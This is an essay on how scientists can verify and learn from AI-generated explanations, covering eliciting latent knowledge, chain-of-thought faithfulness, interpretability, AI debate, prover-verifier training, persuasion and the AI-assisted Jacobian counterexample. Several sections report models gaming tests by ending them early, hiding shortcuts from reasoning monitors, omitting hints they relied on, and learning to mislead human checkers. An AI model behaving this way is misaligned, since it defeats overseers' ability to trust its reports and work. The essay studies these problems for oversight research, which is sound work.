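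The biologists could correct their answers by running a second test that does not rely on light. This would penalise a reporter that imitates biologists with only the first test. But a reporter that imitates biologists with both tests would again get a perfect score, and it would be wrong whenever both tests gave the wrong result for a compound. Better labels therefore move the problem to harder cases, where people most need the system's help.

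Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that such training does not favor the truth over what the questioner thinks is true. It may even favor imitating the questioner. The system's internal categories need not match the biologists', so it may have none that corresponds neatly to "blocks the enzyme". Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report* identifies the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. If that mapping is complicated, predicting what a biologist would conclude from a dim sample could be easier to learn than the mapping.

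People have proposed many remedies, and the Alignment Research Center looked for a way each could fail. One idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary with the system's internal state, since a human simulator would say the same thing about every dim sample. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers. If biologists thought that 90% of dim samples contained a true blocker, it could answer "yes" for a random 90% of them and "it absorbs the light" for the rest. Its answers would then vary with the internal state without being any more truthful.

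This worst-case argument shows that rewarding acceptable answers does not guarantee true ones. It does not establish how often real training produces a human simulator.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out things that influenced the answer. Researchers have tested for this by adding hints to questions. *An AI's "thinking" text* (Naru News, 2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed some of its answers to match a hint. On average, its reasoning mentioned using the hint in only about one in four of those cases.

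Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports that some models, when asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, argued plausibly for "yes" both times. The rate reached 13% in one model but was only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. This low rate is compatible with the hint experiment, because Anthropic counted only cases in which a hint had swayed the model, whereas the 0.04% also reflects how rarely a bias towards "yes" or "no" swayed Claude at all. Conmy also found models using subtly illogical steps to make speculative answers to hard mathematical problems look rigorously proven.

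Another approach is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, inserted five kinds of fault into the written steps of 13 models. Mathematical errors cut the accuracy of small models by 50–60%, but that of large models by much less. Superfluous steps cut accuracy by at most 6%, even in the smallest models. A small model that goes wrong after a false step is inserted was evidently using the text. The large models' results are harder to interpret, because these models may have detected and corrected the error, or they may have worked out the answer without relying on the written steps.

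Written reasoning can still be useful when it is incomplete. In a 2025 OpenAI study, an automated monitor checked for cases where a model ended its tests early to make its work appear to pass. The monitor detected 60% of cases when given only the model's actions, and 95% when also given its reasoning.

But that advantage may disappear if training punishes what the model writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, in a small run that was not part of any released model. According to a passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning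 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs are a good measure, there were 126 shortcuts at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts left out of the written reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned in it would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Anyone who counted only the mentioned ones would have concluded that the model was improving. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Similarly, training a scientific AI system to write reasoning that referees like could make that reasoning worse evidence of how the system reached a result.

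### Reading a model's internals

Researchers can also look at the numbers inside a model. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found internal activity that seemed to represent Texas before the model answered "Austin". To check this, they replaced that activity with the activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Changing the supposed step changed the answer in the expected way, which is much better evidence of faithfulness than the model's own statement that it had thought of Texas.

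A model's internal activity can also reveal information that the model does not report. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the models' internal activity. The best method recovered 89% of the accuracy that the models lost when Bob appeared, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. So the models' internal activity often still contained the right answer when their output was wrong. But the researchers had correct answers to train the probes with, and nobody has those for a new scientific result.

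Newer tools produce something closer to an explanation. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for reading which concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The new version found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier ones, though they describe the work as preliminary. A translation can misrepresent the activity it describes, so it needs the kind of test that the Texas reading passed.

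For years, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work inside, aimed to explain neural networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) announced that the team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text looks more promising. Monitors based on such tools already run on Anthropic's products, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith) explains a similar change by a team at Google DeepMind.

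Lindsey also considers this urgent because written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Even a perfect reading of a model's internals would show only whether its explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer. A faithful explanation can still be false, as the rule about asthma was in the pneumonia program, even though that program was completely readable.

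### Debate between AI systems

When nobody can judge an explanation directly, a second AI system might help by attacking it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate*. The procedure has four steps:

1. Two systems receive a question and defend different answers.
2. They take turns to argue, and each can point out errors in what the other has said.
3. A judge who knows less than either system decides which of them made the better case.
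4. Training rewards the winner, so each system learns to find the other's mistakes.

The hope is that exposing a falsehood is easier than defending it against a capable opponent. Suppose two systems have carried out the same 1,000-step calculation and disagree about the result. The judge cannot repeat the calculation, but can ask each system for its value after step 500. If the values differ, the systems disagree about a step in the first half, and otherwise about a step in the second. Halving the range ten times leaves a single step, which the judge can check by hand.

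In a first experiment, Irving and colleagues used a simple image classifier as the judge. It had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models argue about a story the judge could not read. The models could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help.

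Those judges lacked information, whereas a scientist may be unable to follow a machine's explanation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both situations. Debate clearly helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where everyone saw the same question, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

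A dishonest debater can also construct an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the problem of **obfuscated arguments** in 2020. Suppose an argument has 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is false. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is wrong but not which step is false. A judge who checks one step at random will find nothing wrong 99.9% of the time. Repeatedly halving the range of steps to search does not help, because the honest debater has no correct values to compare.

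*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a different format. One system breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The paper proves that an honest system can win without much more computing power than its opponent, provided that the argument does not depend on tiny changes in those estimates. It is not known whether the arguments scientists care about meet that condition.

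### Training a model to write solutions that a weaker one can check

Another method trains a strong model to write for a weak reader. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried it at OpenAI on school mathematics problems with known answers. They repeated three steps:

1. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct.
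2. They trained a much larger model, the prover, to play two roles. As a "helpful" prover it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. As a "sneaky" prover it earned rewards for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.
3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training, so that it learned to resist the latest tricks.

The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds. People with only a short time to check each solution also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work, although no person had taken part in the training. Writing for a weak machine had made the solutions clearer to people too. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get the right answer, people made nearly twice as many mistakes checking its solutions.

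The helpful prover was clearer, but its accuracy improved only about half as much as that of a model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) suggests having one model find the answer and training another to rewrite the solution in a form that a weaker system can check. This could avoid the loss of accuracy, but the rewritten solution might follow a different route from the original, so a reader could confirm that the answer is right without learning how the first model found it.

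Shao and colleagues (2025) extended the method beyond school problems by training DeepSeekMath-V2 to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, with a second model grading them. The grader could have earned rewards by inventing faults, so they added a check on whether the faults it reported were real. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a very hard examination for university students. But the grader was a strong model, so the result shows that machines can check each other's written proofs and gives less evidence about whether a weaker judge could.

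The school and Putnam problems have accepted solutions, but in research nobody can say during training which of a prover's new explanations are true.

### Persuasion without truth

Kirchner and colleagues also found that people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. The prover was learning to make false solutions convincing to a small model, and this made them more convincing to people too.

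Ordinary training can have this effect without anyone intending it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after training that rewarded answers people approved of. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it made them better at convincing people, who had three to ten minutes to check each answer. People accepted 65% of the wrong answers to reading questions after the training, up from 41% before it. For wrong computer programs, the figure rose from 30% to 48%. Christiano and colleagues had warned of this result, although the experiment does not show that the models knew their answers were wrong.

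Studies of political persuasion support the same conclusion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models talked with nearly 77,000 people about political issues. The models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, and the techniques that made them more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reported that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. People's opinions and donations don't show whether a system's claims are true, and a persuasive system may well be right. But a scientist who feels convinced by an AI system's explanation should give that feeling little weight, because the system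 might have convinced her of a false one too.

Khan and colleagues' debates seem to show the opposite, since training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. The difference is that each debater faced an opponent who had read the same story and could expose a false claim by quoting from it. In the other experiments, the person heard from only one system, and in Wen and colleagues' experiment had little time to check what it said.

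### Conditions for checking an explanation

People do not need all of the following conditions to check whether an explanation is true of the world, but each one that holds makes the check stronger:

- The explanation rules something out, and its supporters say before the test what would count against it.
- It predicts something that rival explanations do not, in a case that nobody used to construct it.
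- Somebody can change the supposed cause and measure the effect.
- The measurements do not depend on the word of the system that gave the explanation.
- The explanation breaks down into steps that a person or a trusted program can judge one at a time.
- A critic with the same information and comparable ability has a reason to look for mistakes.
- People can use the explanation on new cases without the system, and do better than equally skilled people who lack it.

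Checking whether the explanation is faithful requires access to the system itself:

- Researchers can find an internal step that the explanation mentions, change it, and see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies.
- If they rely on written reasoning, they know whether training rewarded or punished the system for what it wrote there.

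## Teaching people what a machine has found

A true explanation does people little good until some of them have learned it. Mathematicians had to learn one quickly in July 2026, when an AI system helped refute the Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to a question Ott-Heinrich Keller asked in 1939.

### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The conjecture is about **polynomial maps**, rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One such rule turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²). It sends (3, 1) to (3, 10). Subtracting x² from the second number undoes it, so mathematicians call it invertible.

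The **Jacobian determinant** of a map measures how much it magnifies small areas, or small volumes when there are three variables, near a given point. A fixed formula gives the determinant from a square table of how fast each output changes with each input. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map sends different points very close to that point to different places. Keller asked whether a polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere must be invertible as a whole, and not only near each point.

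On 19 July Levent Alpöge announced a map in three variables for which it does not. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, record that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Terence Tao writes it out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. With x, y and z as the inputs, the three outputs are:

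F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

An invertible map cannot send two points to the same place, but this one sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). The first is easy to check, because every term containing x or y vanishes. For the second, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and the outputs are:

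F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

F₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The determinant takes more work. The case y = 0 is short enough to do by hand, and the nine rates of change are then:

| | With x | With y | With z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **F₁** | 0 | 3xz | 1 |
| **F₂** | 3z | 1 + 6x²z | 3x |
| **F₃** | 2 − 3x²z | −3x² | −x³ |

When y is zero, if we write k for x²z, the usual formula gives (18k − 18k²) + (18k² − 18k − 2) = −2, so everything that depends on x and z cancels. When y is not zero, there are many more terms, but they cancel too. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a few lines of code that do the whole calculation. Ramos and colleagues verified both properties in the proof assistant Isabelle, in an entry dated 20 July.

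So within about a day anyone could be certain that the conjecture was false. But the check makes the map look like an enormous coincidence. Tao points out that the determinant of a map of degree seven could have about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant, all of which must be zero. Each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Someone who has only done the check also doesn't know why three points collide or how to make another such map.

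### What Tao's "digestion" added

Tao's post of 21 July draws on geometric explanations that other people had already found, and tries to reduce the number of apparent miracles. It starts with the multiplication of polynomials. Take the cubic

s²t − ¼t³ = t(s − ½t)(s + ½t)

and suppose someone wants to write it as a linear expression L times a quadratic expression Q. Any of the three factors can serve as L, and the other two then multiply to give Q. The map that takes a pair (L, Q) to its product therefore sends three different pairs to this cubic, and it does the same for almost every other cubic.

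Alpöge's map is a version of this multiplication. In Tao's formulas, a point (x, y, z) represents a pair whose linear part is xs + (1 + xy)t. The three colliding points have linear parts t, s − ½t and −s − ½t, which are the factors of the cubic above, apart from a change of sign. The points collide because they represent three ways of splitting that cubic.

Tao also explains why points close together never collide. Suppose a cubic has roots 1, 2 and 3, and L has the root 1. Changing the coefficients slightly moves the roots slightly, and the one still near 1 must belong to L. This would fail if L and Q shared a root, since a double root at 1 could split into 0.99 and 1.01, with no way to tell which belonged to L. Tao excludes such cases by requiring the resultant of L and Q to equal 1, since the resultant is a number that is zero exactly when they share a root. This also removes a trivial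 ambiguity, because doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged but doubles the resultant.

A harder step remains. The pairs (L, Q) have to form a disguised copy of ordinary three-dimensional space, or the map would not be one that Keller's question covers. If L = as + bt and Q = cs² + dst + et², there are five coefficients. Tao imposes two conditions on them, that the resultant equals 1 and that the coefficient of s²t in the product equals 1:

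a²e − abd + b²c = 1

ad + bc = 1

When a is not zero, these equations determine d and e and leave b and c free. When a is zero, they become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, which forces b and c to be 1 and leaves d and e free. Each value of a thus leaves exactly two free numbers, as in ordinary space, and Tao shows by calculation that the pieces fit together without a break. The 1,300 cancellations then follow, because the variables are complex numbers, the determinant of a map that never merges nearby points is never zero, and a polynomial that is never zero over the complex numbers must be constant.

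Tao admitted that he had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why the pairs form ordinary space. In August, van Dobben de Bruyn's *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) gave a general theorem for determining exactly when certain spaces of this kind are equivalent to ordinary space, and it covers Tao's case without coordinates. He used no AI for that paper, but he notes that Andy Jiang had posted the first geometric account a day after the announcement and had also found it with AI. Tao, too, discussed the problem with a chatbot. So AI helped with some of the explaining, although people decided when an explanation was good enough.

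### Using the idea in new cases

Other mathematicians soon used the example in their own work. Gao (2026) reports in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* that Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July, and that Speyer explained them three days later using the tangent lines of a plane curve. Gao then constructed counterexamples in every dimension above two, in which a typical point can have as many preimages as one likes. Claude Fable 5 helped with Gao's proofs and writing, but Gao reports that the main idea was his own. In October, de Bondt (2026), in *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture*, built a counterexample in 90 dimensions with an especially simple form and also used Alpöge's map against a related conjecture. The two-variable case of Keller's question is still open.

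Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how a person could have found the map. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026), he starts from the fact that no output of an invertible polynomial map can be a product of two simpler polynomials, because undoing the map turns each output into a single variable, such as x, which does not factor. The third output of Alpöge's map does factor, as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). Van den Essen therefore began with the simple factorable polynomial x + x²y + x³z and looked for two other polynomials that made the determinant constant, taking the simplest choice at each step. He arrived at Alpöge's map, apart from a rescaling of the variables.

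A good undergraduate could work through every step of this derivation, which makes it excellent teaching material. It is weaker as evidence that mathematicians had been close to the answer, because van den Essen chose his starting point after seeing Alpöge's third output. He says his first reaction to a similar idea was that it was too much to hope for.

In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show that a scaling symmetry and two simple conditions determine which terms can appear in the map, but they don't explain the coefficients. Tao's construction also produces the coefficients, and it lets a reader see what would happen if one of its conditions were dropped.

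### Experiments designed by computer

Krenn's group has been learning physics from its own programs for more than a decade. According to Max Planck Research (2024), this began after four physicists had spent three months looking for an experiment that would produce a complicated kind of entanglement between photons. Krenn wrote a program, Melvin, that tried out combinations of lasers, mirrors and other components, and it found a working design within hours.

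In 2017 the group published a new way to entangle photons, called entanglement by path identity. Its principle is simple once stated. Certain crystals can turn one photon of laser light into a pair of photons. Suppose one crystal would produce two horizontally polarised photons and another would produce two vertically polarised ones. The physicists line up the crystals so that a pair from either one leaves along exactly the same paths, which then don't reveal which crystal produced it. The two photons are entangled, so neither has a definite polarisation of its own, but measurements of them always agree. Photons from different crystals don't have to meet.

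Designs like these took weeks to understand, because the physicists had to find such a principle among all the components. Theseus does part of that work by drawing each experiment as a graph. For example, a square can represent an experiment with four photons. Its corners are the photons' paths, and each side is a crystal that can send one photon to each of its two ends. The experiment succeeds when every corner receives exactly one photon. This can happen in two ways, with either the top and bottom crystals firing or the left and right ones. If the first pair of crystals produces horizontal photons and the second pair vertical ones, the four photons are entangled, being all horizontal or all vertical. A physicist can also see from the drawing that removing the left-hand crystal would leave only one of the two ways, so the entanglement would disappear. She can see this without a calculation,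 as de Regt and Dieks's criterion of intelligibility requires.

The group was less successful with gravitational-wave detectors, which use lasers to measure tiny distortions of space from events such as black hole collisions. Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used algorithms to search for better designs and found more than a dozen that are in theory more sensitive than the best human ones. Krenn and Champion report that the physicists could compute by hand or with software how the designs would perform, but after half a year of analysis still could not see the overall idea that made the designs work.

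According to Max Planck Research, Krenn runs these searches with algorithms that explore possible combinations, rather than neural networks, and he knows how the algorithms work. The designs are also fully visible. But the team lacked a description of the detectors that would let someone predict the effect of removing a component. Until engineers have one, it is harder for them to judge whether a small imperfection would ruin a detector's theoretical advantage, and they are cautious about radical changes to an instrument that costs billions of dollars.

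### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) measured how much people had learned, which neither of these groups did. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* describes their work with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. They wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not, and then teach them to some of the world's best players.

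The researchers first looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and kept only those that were both new and teachable. A concept counted as new if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. To test whether it was teachable, the researchers trained a weaker version of the network on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether that version chose better moves in other positions of the same kind.

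Four grandmasters then went through three phases. They solved a set of puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. All four improved:

| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
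| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The low scores in the first phase suggest that AlphaZero's ideas were unfamiliar even to grandmasters. But only four players took part, and if each had been equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in 16. The experiment also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on similar puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain could have come from practice or from an easier second set of puzzles.

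It is also unclear exactly what the players learned. The researchers gave them examples without explaining them in words, and a player can develop a feeling for a type of position without being able to say why a move works. AlphaZero's concepts may be difficult to put into words in any case. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in the deeper layers, which make it play so well, accuracy fell to 50–65%.

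Even so, the filter for teachability is useful, because a grandmaster's time is scarce and the researchers could discard unpromising concepts by testing them on a machine first.

### Tao's five stages

A grandmaster who has learned something from AlphaZero can use it at once, but a mathematical result also has to reach other mathematicians. Tao describes what has to happen to a solution in five stages:

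1. **Generation.** Somebody, or some system, produces a proof.
2. **Verification.** People or programs confirm that it is correct.
3. **Exposition.** Somebody writes it up so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. **Digestion.** Other mathematicians accept the result, absorb it and use it in their own work.
5. **Entry into the standard theory.** Textbooks present the result in its natural generality, with the best proof in place of the first one.

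The Jacobian counterexample went through the first three stages in a few days, and the papers by Gao and de Bondt belong to the fourth. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed the second stage in a day but has barely begun the fourth. Tao expects AI to produce proofs faster than people can verify them, verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up, and readable papers faster than referees can review them. The last stage is the slowest, and he considers it the most valuable. AI systems depend on it too, because they learned their mathematics from theories that people spent centuries organizing.

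Tao thinks mathematicians should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would treat a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a program has verified it. The rule makes more sense as a proposal about credit than as a doubt about the theorem, because if a program verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, number theorists could rely on the result immediately. At present the first person to prove a theorem gets most of the reward, and Tao wants more of it to go to the people who explain, referee and reorganise.

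### Writing that is too smooth

Tao warns that an exposition can be so polished that it is easy to read but hard to learn from. When people write up a proof, they tend to leave traces of the parts they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. Readers learn from these where to slow down. An AI system can remove these traces along with the typos, and present routine and brilliant steps in the same tone.

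As an example, Tao reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered with his own frustrated notes from when he was a young man. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and eventually he sought them out. But this is the experience of one exceptional reader. Many others presumably gave up on Bourgain's papers and would have welcomed a clearer version.

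An author can also say openly which steps are hard, without making readers struggle through them. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, write that such an account identifies which parts of an argument contribute most to the result, which are new and which are routine. Readers can then judge whether the method will work elsewhere and whether a mistake in one line is likely to invalidate the argument. It is less clear whether an AI system can supply this information. In First Proof, the problems that took people longest were not always the hardest for the machines, so readers may need help with a step that is easy for the system.

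### Thurston on what proofs are for

Much of this goes back to the American mathematician William Thurston. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he argues that mathematicians succeed if their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math", a phrase that Tao quotes, and not by meeting a quota of theorems. Thurston thought the controversy over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

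As a young man, Thurston worked on foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers like the pages of a book, and proved a series of dramatic theorems much faster than anyone else in the field. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising their students to avoid it, because they had heard that Thurston was cleaning it out. He did not think he had exhausted it, and plenty of interesting questions remained. But his papers gave the answers in a style that few people could learn from, and he had left others little reason to join in.

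When Thurston turned to three-dimensional spaces, he changed his approach. He spent much of his time explaining his way of thinking in lectures and widely circulated notes, and he left many theorems for other people to prove. By his own account, this slowed his output of theorems, but a large community learned to use his methods. If a superior scientist works through a field's open problems in a week, people could leave that field as they left Thurston's earlier one, unless somebody also explains the thinking behind the results.

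### A Teacher AI

Krenn and Champion propose giving some of that work to a **Teacher AI**, which would take a solution, either its own or another system's, and explain the ideas behind it to scientists. The scientists could ask it questions. It would draw diagrams, find further examples that use the same idea, and set exercises to check whether the scientists had understood. For physics, it would also need access to the simulators that human researchers use, so that it could try things out while preparing a lesson. Much of this resembles the teaching half of the Scientific Understanding Test, but that test examines the teacher, whereas the Teacher AI is meant to help the student.

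They prefer this to looking inside the system that made the discovery, because people learn from one another by talking, not by examining each other's neurons. The comparison is somewhat too optimistic, because a human teacher usually works from material that other experts have checked, whereas a Teacher AI would often be the only source for what it taught, and it can be wrong even when it explains things fluently. The exercises are the best safeguard in the proposal, provided that a simulator or an experiment, rather than the Teacher AI, checks the answers.

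Krenn and Champion had seen no practical work on such a system, so the nearest evidence comes from ordinary education. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026) reported on a Stanford review, which found that few studies of AI and learning could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

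In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practise mathematics, some of them with GPT-4. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A second version of the chatbot gave teacher-written hints instead of answers. Students who used it did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam as those without AI. Neither version improved exam results, despite the large gains in practice.

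At Harvard, Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared a carefully designed AI tutor with a physics class taught by good modern methods. Students learned about twice as much from the tutor, in less time. But the researchers had written correct step-by-step solutions into the tutor's instructions, because language models of the time made too many mistakes without them. Nobody can write such solutions for a discovery that no person yet understands. In mathematics, a proof assistant could do part of this job by checking each statement the AI teacher makes, but those checks would not show the student which statements matter.

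Professional scientists also know better than schoolchildren how to test themselves, and they have more reason to. But the Turkish result should still worry a physicist who can follow a Teacher AI's account of a detector while the system is answering her questions, because she may not have learned enough to improve the next detector without it.

### What made some results easier to learn

Several things made the Jacobian map easier to learn from. It fits in three lines, so everyone could look at all of it. A mathematician who guessed how it worked could test the guess on a computer in seconds. The map was also based on multiplying polynomials, which every mathematician already understood. When Alpöge released his 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it had none of these advantages, except that specialists knew some of its methods.

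Small size alone did not make a finding understandable. A detector design is compact compared with that proof, but half a year of study still did not explain it. The physicists' successes depended more on finding a description that lets a person change one part and predict the result. Tao's pairs of factors do this for the Jacobian map, and Theseus's graphs do it for photons. Nobody had such a description for chess, but the players still learned something from examples with immediate feedback, perhaps because the researchers had selected concepts that a weaker network could learn.

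These comparisons are rough because the cases differ in how many people worked on them. A famous conjecture attracted leading mathematicians from around the world within hours, and they had AI systems to help them. A small team worked on the detector designs with the tools of a few years ago, and another group might explain those designs next month. Researchers could separate the effect of the description from the effect of the effort by giving the same machine-made result to two similar groups of experts, one with the bare solution and the other with a graph or a worked explanation, and later testing both groups on new problems without the machine.

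## Whether being given an explanation amounts to understanding

Someone can hear the true explanation of an event, believe it, and still not understand why the event happened. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a house that burned down because of faulty wiring. The owner tells his young son the cause, and the boy believes him. Because his father is a reliable source, the boy knows that faulty wiring caused the fire, but he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

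A loose connection can set fire to the wood around it because it resists the current and heats up. A current of 10 amperes through half an ohm of resistance produces 10² × 0.5 = 50 watts, about as much heat as a soldering iron, in a spot that may be no bigger than a match head. An electrician who understands this can also see why the fuse may not prevent the fire. A fuse cuts off the power when the current is too high, and a loose connection does not raise the current.

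Malfatti (2019), in *On Understanding and Testimony*, suggests a simpler explanation, that the child does not know what "faulty wiring" means. That may be true of a five-year-old, but it cannot be the whole answer. An older sister might know what wires are and assume that a faulty one just stops working. She would understand her father's sentence and still not see how the fire started.

### The argument that testimony cannot pass on understanding

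**Testimony**, in the philosophers' sense, is coming to believe something because someone, or some system, says so. It is an efficient way to gain knowledge. In an example of Jennifer Lackey's, a tourist arriving at a station in Chicago asks the first adult she meets for directions to the Sears Tower. She comes to know the way, although the passer-by did nearly all the work. Linda Zagzebski and Alison Hills think that nobody can gain understanding so cheaply. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

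1. A person understands why something happened only if she grasps the explanation.
2. Grasp consists of abilities, which she has to develop and use herself.
3. Testimony can give her beliefs, and even knowledge, but not abilities.
4. Testimony therefore cannot give her understanding.

Zagzebski, quoted in Boyd's *Testifying Understanding* (2017), allows that "a good teacher can sometimes recreate the conditions that produce understanding". The student still has to reach that understanding herself. Malfatti compares this with learning to swim, where someone can listen carefully to advice about the backstroke and believe all of it, but will not be able to swim until she gets into the water. Access to more information is not enough by itself either, since, as Stuart puts it, standing in an archive is not the same as understanding history.

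Hills lists six abilities that come with understanding why something happened. Someone who understands the house fire can:

- follow another person's explanation of it;
- explain it in her own words;
- conclude, on hearing that the wiring is faulty, that the house may burn down;
- draw a similar conclusion in a similar case, such as a corroded plug;
- give the right explanation on hearing that the house burned down;
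- give the right explanation of a similar event, such as a scorched socket.

The boy could do some of this by rote, because he has learned to connect the words "faulty wiring" and "fire" in both directions, but he would fail if the question were about a plug or a socket.

### Boyd's case for easy understanding

Boyd accepts that nobody can give someone else a grasp of something, but denies that the conclusion follows. The hearer may already have all the abilities she needs and lack only a fact. Suppose a baseball fan who knows the game sees, for the first time, a pitcher deliberately throw four balls out of reach, which lets the batter walk to first base. A friend tells her that this batter is very good and the next one is weak. As soon as she takes in the sentence, she understands why the pitcher did it.

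Whether an explanation is easy to understand depends on the hearer. Boyd imagines a boxer who has fought right-handed opponents for years and is told that beating a left-hander is the same, except that she has to counter the left hand instead of the right. She may understand at once, whereas a beginner told the same thing would need months in the ring.

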